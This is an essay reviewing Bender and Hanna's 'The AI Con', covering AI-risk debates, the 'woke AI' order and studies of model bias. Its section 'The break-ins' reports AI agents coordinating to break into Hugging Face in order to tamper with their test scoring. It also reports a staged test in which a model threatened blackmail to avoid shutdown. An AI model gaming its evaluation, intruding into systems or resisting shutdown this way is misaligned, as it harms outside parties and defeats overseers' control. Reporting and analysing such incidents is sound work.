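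On the April 2024 episode, Gebru said that she and Torres, a former member of these circles, were writing a paper on general AI and kept having to stop to explain who believed what. Torres suggested defining the whole bundle first and let her veto the acronym because it was so strange. Their paper traces the movements back to early twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru therefore saw Andreessen's attack on existential risk as a dispute within the same group of movements. She said the group moves between utopia and apocalypse and sees outsiders as "not really people to talk to".

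This history explains a good deal, including why so much money went into a goal that few members of the public had asked for. It can also weaken a claim that rests on trust. If someone believes in superintelligence only because their friends do, their confidence isn't evidence for anyone else. But a belief's origins can't show that it is false. In the same episode, Hanna complained that people like Andreessen have "no concept of variance". Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced that word, was a committed eugenicist, but that doesn't weaken her point.

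In *AGI*, an episode on the scenario "AI 2027", Bender and Hanna (2025) dismiss it as resting on "TESCREAL nonsense". But the scenario gives dates, so anyone can compare it with events without knowing its writers' views on colonizing space. The TESCREAL label also doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Nobody has shown that Sanders, for example, is a transhumanist. Skeptics come from different backgrounds too. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with an AI entrepreneur who rejects the doomers' case, published in Quillette, a magazine few of Bender and Hanna's allies would choose to read.

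Their opponents do this too. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, gives reasons to take existential risk seriously. He argues that nothing suggests evolution reached the upper limit of intelligence, so people can probably build machines much more intelligent than humans, perhaps soon. An AI can be highly capable and still have goals that leave no room for human welfare, and almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Häggström then says that AI ethicists rarely answer these arguments, and he looks for psychological explanations of why they don't accept them, which are no better as a refutation than the TESCREAL label.

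### Does talk of extinction distract?

Bender and Hanna complain that if politicians and journalists focus on extinction, they may give less attention to wrongful arrests and bad hospital software. This complaint doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, includes data centers and AI weapons among the things people are ignoring. Gebru told Wired the same year that the doom talk is "meant to distract us".

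Häggström replies that attention need not be a fixed quantity. More concern about extinction might take attention from AI ethics, or it might persuade people that AI in general deserves scrutiny and so help both causes. He cites two early tests. Grunewald found that measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after two famous open letters about extreme risk, though ChatGPT's success alone could have caused the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on present harms.

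Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a larger test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants already worried more about those immediate harms than about catastrophe.

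This is strong evidence against the claim as it applies to the public, but weaker evidence about legislatures, where hours and staff are limited and one bill can displace another. Bender and Hanna's example from Congress doesn't much help their case, because they complain that Senator Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums to the topic, which left eight for everything else. Headlines and surveys can't show whether anyone *intends* to distract.

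### The break-ins

Bender and Hanna also write that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin— we'd say even nonexistent". In 2025 they could point out that the most alarming cases came from staged tests. At the Sanders panel, the physicist Max Tegmark described one in which a model, told that it would soon be shut down, threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair. Bender said that Anthropic, which ran the test, "did some interactive fiction with Claude" and a story of that kind came out.

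In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent is a model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. Fortune (2026) summarizes two reports on the incident, one by OpenAI and one by the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research. More than 1,200 agents coordinated over an improvised message board, and more than 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to tamper with the automated scoring of their test. OpenAI took a week to notice. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four cases of its own in which models broke into outside systems because of a mistake in the setup. The models believed, or had at least been told, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they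 had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did.

These incidents support parts of the case for existential risk, because AI systems pursued a goal by means that nobody had approved, many of them worked together, and the people in charge found out late. But nobody died, and cheating on an exam is a long way from trying to take over the world, so the evidence on extinction can still be called thin, though not nonexistent. Futrelle (2026) goes further in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, and argues from the recent reports that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

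Bender and Hanna first responded on August 3, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated*. They criticized Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for saying that the singularity was already here. They had a point. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an expert who agreed that an agent's break-in at a company didn't prove Altman's claim. The show notes include a joke about "mathy maths combusting into consciousness", but consciousness has no bearing on whether an agent can break into a company.

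The two detailed reports came out after that episode, so its hosts couldn't have considered them, but they were public by the time of the September 17 newsletter. In it, Bender and colleagues called the alarm a "Doomerist tempest" that had "escaped its teacup" and repeated the line about nonexistent evidence unchanged. They also recommended Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue", which argues against the idea that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment".

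At its best, this reply is about responsibility. OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and failed to watch it, and calling the agents "rogue" makes that sound like bad luck. The hosts are right to ridicule that excuse. But a company that is to blame for what its agents did still needs to know how agents behave. In May Bender had described agents as text extruding machines connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world". Hundreds of agents attacking the same company for much the same purpose were not acting at random. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI responsible has reason to say so, because it is easier to blame a company for foreseeable behavior than for random behavior.

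### The quarrel with Sanders

Bender and Hanna have been hardest on Bernie Sanders, whose views on labor they mostly share. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) objected to an op-ed in which Sanders warned that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, and to a report from his Senate committee predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The committee had used ChatGPT for the analysis, hadn't talked directly to workers who faced displacement, and had quoted Elon Musk and the head of Anthropic. That criticism is hard to answer, because asking a chatbot which jobs chatbots can do is not labor research. Muldowney still backed several of the report's proposals, including a 32-hour week and a "robot tax".

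Phillips (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the country has strict safety rules. Phillips was answering the part of the left that calls such alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that spreads the industry's exaggerations by accepting them as true. Jacobin published his article the day after Seymour's. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney took Seymour's side, and their September newsletter mocked the "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" forming around the issue, a reference to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Sanders.

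In November the hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 turned to other Democrats. The episode's references include a Politico article about the party's "2028 brainstorm on AI safety" and a TIME article in which critics call a permitting bill a "massive giveaway" to the data center industry. It is reasonable to worry that a politician will talk about superintelligence and still vote for more data centers. That worry doesn't apply to Sanders, who in December 2025 called for a moratorium on new ones. Bender and Hanna had celebrated the growing opposition to data centers on their show in August, as a "palate cleanser" after the bad news.

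## Their answer to "woke AI" and the politics of their own criticism

Many conservatives have a different complaint about AI, that developers have built progressive politics into it. On July 23, 2025, President Trump turned that complaint into federal purchasing policy with an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

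### What the order requires

Under the order, whose official text is the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the information is incomplete or contradictory.
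- Ideological neutrality: the model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to everyone else. Vendors can be open about a model's built-in judgments by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before users interact with it. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

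The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also calls for federal AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". It recommends deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The application so far has mostly been paperwork. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies to ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, user guides, and a way to report biased output. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts that request the same thing from opposite political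 sides. The instructions lapse after two years unless the office extends them. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying them to its contracts.

Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", but a later proposal named DEI again. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft singled out DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favor, according to the law firm analysis Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Industry objected to much of the clause, and in June the agency asked for comments on a revised version, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) recounts. The revision made the duty on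 bias stricter. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that contractors would have to ensure that a system complied, rather than make "commercial efforts to ensure" it.

### Vikings and popes

Supporters of the order have a good example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures that George Mason University (2025) summarized as "Asian Vikings, Black Nazis, and Native American popes". Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense.

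Google had a reason for the tuning, since image generators trained on web photos tend to reproduce stereotypes, such as lawyers who are nearly all white men. But it decided what users should see without telling them, and some of the results were false. Another company's hidden adjustment might lean the other way, so people of any politics have reason to want disclosure. A government is also entitled to insist on accuracy in what it buys. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the plan, presents the changes to federal guidance as a way to uphold free speech and American values.

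The example is less useful as evidence that the country needed an order. Public ridicule had made Google withdraw the feature seventeen months earlier.

### "Winning the Race to Hell"

Bender and Hanna criticized the Action Plan in a podcast episode recorded on August 4, 2025. Their guests were Sarah Myers West and Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 describes the plan as full of "hype, Sinophobia, and gifts for Silicon Valley".

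Bender argued that the plan passes off right-wing ideology as objective truth. She is right about its details. Trump's order gives "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of concepts that distort AI, and includes no examples from the right. Both terms are contested, but researchers study both. In a 2019 study that the book describes, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that hospitals and insurers used to identify patients who needed extra care. It predicted patients' needs from past spending on their care. Less had been spent on Black patients who were just as sick, so the software underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from about 18% to 47%. The order's truth-seeking principle requires a model to report that finding accurately, but a cautious vendor might make the model hedge for fear of promoting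 "systemic racism".

Removing climate change from a guide to risk is also hard to defend as neutral. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler argues that plans to interfere with AI-generated speech "are not neutral". Still, the order's general wording is better than its examples. A rule against hidden partisan judgments would also cover a model with a hidden bias toward Trump, if officials enforced it evenly.

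Bender also argued that no language model pursues truth, so a demand for "truth-seeking" models makes no sense. Even if she is right, this doesn't answer the complaint, because a model can favor one side without pursuing truth, just as a loaded die favors one number. In July 2025, about two weeks before the order, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok new instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Grok was soon posting praise of Hitler. A few sentences from its developer had helped to change what it posted, whether or not it sought truth.

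Bender's work also gives reasons to expect models to favor some viewpoints. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors warned that web text overrepresents dominant viewpoints and that models trained on it will reproduce them. They expected this bias to work against marginalized people, but their argument implies that no model is neutral by default.

Hanna described the plan as part of a series of conservative complaints about search engines and social media. Some of those complaints were weak. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (PNAS, 2022), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, found that Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Other complaints had more merit. In 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and its chief executive later called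 the block a mistake. Claims about chatbots still need their own evidence, and this history is a reason to ask for it.

Brennan said that procurement lets the government impose its own agenda, and later events have supported her. The March draft of the GSA clause would have required AI providers to let the government use their systems for any "lawful Government purpose." Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects that condition to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation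 for Anthropic's speech, but that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September 2026.

But all governments set conditions on what they buy. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to check certain AI systems for discrimination before using them, and conservatives could call that an agenda too. Brennan's objection is stronger when officials can punish a company for its opinions than when they only ask it to show how its product behaves.

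### Do the models lean left?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers by 24 models to 30 political questions on subjects such as gun control and transgender rights. For 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Democrats saw a left slant too, though a smaller one than Republicans did. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

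This is good evidence that the complaint had a basis in early 2025, though companies have since replaced those models. It doesn't show that anyone slanted the models on purpose, which the order forbids. Musk has promised a chatbot free of "woke" bias, yet people saw xAI's models as among the most left-leaning. The method also measures perception, so an accurate answer can count as slanted if one party disputes the facts.

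The order's two principles may conflict. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They trained some only to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday and scientific facts meant to be free of politics. The resulting models still preferred left-leaning political statements. Nobody has fully explained why, and the training data may have contained political cues that the researchers missed.

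A left-leaning model can also discriminate in the way Bender and Hanna would predict. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models which described Black people favorably when asked directly still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote openly about race but left the hidden prejudice in place. Conservatives who complain about a model's progressive answers and critics who complain about its racist decisions can therefore both be right.

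### Their declared politics

Bender and Hanna are open about their politics. In the preface, they write that their work often means contending with "racism, sexism, and white supremacy". One of their favorite replacements for "AI" is "a racist pile of linear algebra". Near the end of the book, in a line that Wink quotes, they reject technology that "reproduces and enables systems of oppression", and they argue for more labor unions. On the September 2026 reading list, Bender and colleagues recommend Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* and Gil Duran's *The Nerd Reich* as studies of how AI "is tied up with fascism". Bender and Hanna aren't loyal to a party, since they have criticized leading Democrats as well as Sanders, an independent, on their podcast. But Crane, who reviewed the book for the socialist site Counterfire, thought it could "arm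 and motivate our own side".

Bender and Hanna don't claim to be neutral in the preface, the opening chapter or the reading list. The closest thing to such a claim is a blurb on the book's website, in which the musician Brian Eno calls the book "objective". Bender and Hanna criticize the "view from nowhere", the idea that people can know truths without their own experience coloring that knowledge. They give the example of ecologists who learned from Indigenous communities that controlled burns help to prevent wildfires.

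That example shows that a view can come from a particular standpoint and still be tested against evidence. Some people learned about controlled burns from experience before others did, but anyone can measure whether a forest that has had them burns less fiercely. Similarly, concern about racism may have led a researcher to check hospital software for bias, but the records could have shown none.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values can help scientists choose what to study and decide how much evidence to demand, because some mistakes do more damage than others. But she says values may not replace evidence. By that standard, Bender and Hanna can demand strong proof from a company whose errors will harm hospital patients or people under arrest, but they can't accept a claim because it suits their side.

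### Where politics bends the argument

They sometimes do this when they write about opponents' motives. In a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*, they call Marc Andreessen's warning that "developed societies are depopulating" coded language for white, Western countries not having enough babies. But Andreessen's sentence continues "all over the world, across cultures", and South Korea had the lowest birth rate when he wrote it. He may have objectionable views about population, but this sentence isn't evidence of them.

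They also write that people who warn of existential risk "really mean" a risk to those who are "well-off, white, Western, and able-bodied". *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on the Substack newsletter Bentham's Bulldog, points out that human extinction would kill everyone else too. The reviewer compares reading the book to going back to "the world of peak woke". One piece of evidence is that Bender and Hanna find the philosopher John Searle's best-known thought experiment "extremely othering". Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules, and concluded that following rules isn't understanding. In this case, Bender's politics led her to criticize an argument for a conclusion close to her own.

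The review is stronger on a passage about whether human brains might also be pattern-learning machines. Bender and Hanna respond that people who make this comparison devalue what it means to be human, and that the sharpest critiques have come from "Black, brown, poor, queer, and disabled scholars and activists". The reviewer takes this as calling the objection racist. That is a little unfair, but Bender and Hanna don't answer the objection. Who makes a critique has no bearing on whether brains and language models learn in similar ways. The reviewer also has commitments, including to longtermism, and the review should face the same test.

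Jerry Lawson, a lawyer, calls the book "a polemic disguised as analysis" in LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) and objects to its "relentless negativity", but he doesn't accuse Bender and Hanna of party politics. In his best example, they criticize business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that AI could be a great opportunity for equality in education, without naming him in the text or mentioning his book on the subject. They expect a privileged few to use the tools with attentive teachers while everyone else gets the tools instead of teachers, and they say they know this from the history of educational technology.

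Lawson replies that he thinks AI would have helped him when he taught in a very poor part of West Virginia. Neither side offers much evidence, but some exists. Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank studied a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which teachers guided students in using a chatbot. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that these students did markedly better on tests than those who weren't in the program, though they had also had extra lessons. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in a Turkish high school. Students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Bender and Hanna were right that supervision and design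 matter, but wrong to be sure that only privileged students would benefit.

Wink complains that Bender and Hanna find "nothing redeeming" in AI. Taken literally, this is untrue, because they accept spell-checkers and tools for radiologists, and they admire Te Hiku Media's Māori language technology, which Wink mentions in his own notes. His complaint fits their treatment of chatbots much better. He asks whether a chatbot might be a way into therapy for some people, and objects that they consider only the risk of suicide. In 2025, too late for the book, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI*. Its users' symptoms of depression fell by about half, much more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial shows that a list of failures is not enough to judge the whole idea of therapy chatbots, although it doesn't show that an unsupervised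 one is safe, because staff monitored the conversations.

### Readers who share their politics

The book's faults don't seem to come simply from its politics, since a critic with similar politics sees them too. In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (The India Forum, 2025), the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju agrees that "greedy corporations" dominate the industry, that workers' contributions go unacknowledged and that biased software harms people of color in the United States. But he faults Bender and Hanna for leaving out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, part of which went to researchers who used AI to predict the shapes of proteins.

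Raju's main scientific objection is to the claim that language models only repeat their training data. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the written moves of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. Memorizing games would not require one. The model may still lack understanding in Bender's sense, but "parrot" describes it poorly.

The website for *The AI Con* quotes a similar judgment from New Scientist, whose reviewer thought many of the arguments about harm to society would convince even readers who believe Bender and Hanna underrate the technology. Raju thinks that underrating its power also somewhat weakens their politics, because it leads them to underestimate how many jobs are at risk. He compares India's software workers to the textile mill workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, who were fairly well off until the mills closed about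 forty years ago. Their sudden poverty, he writes, contributed to the rise of sectarian politics.
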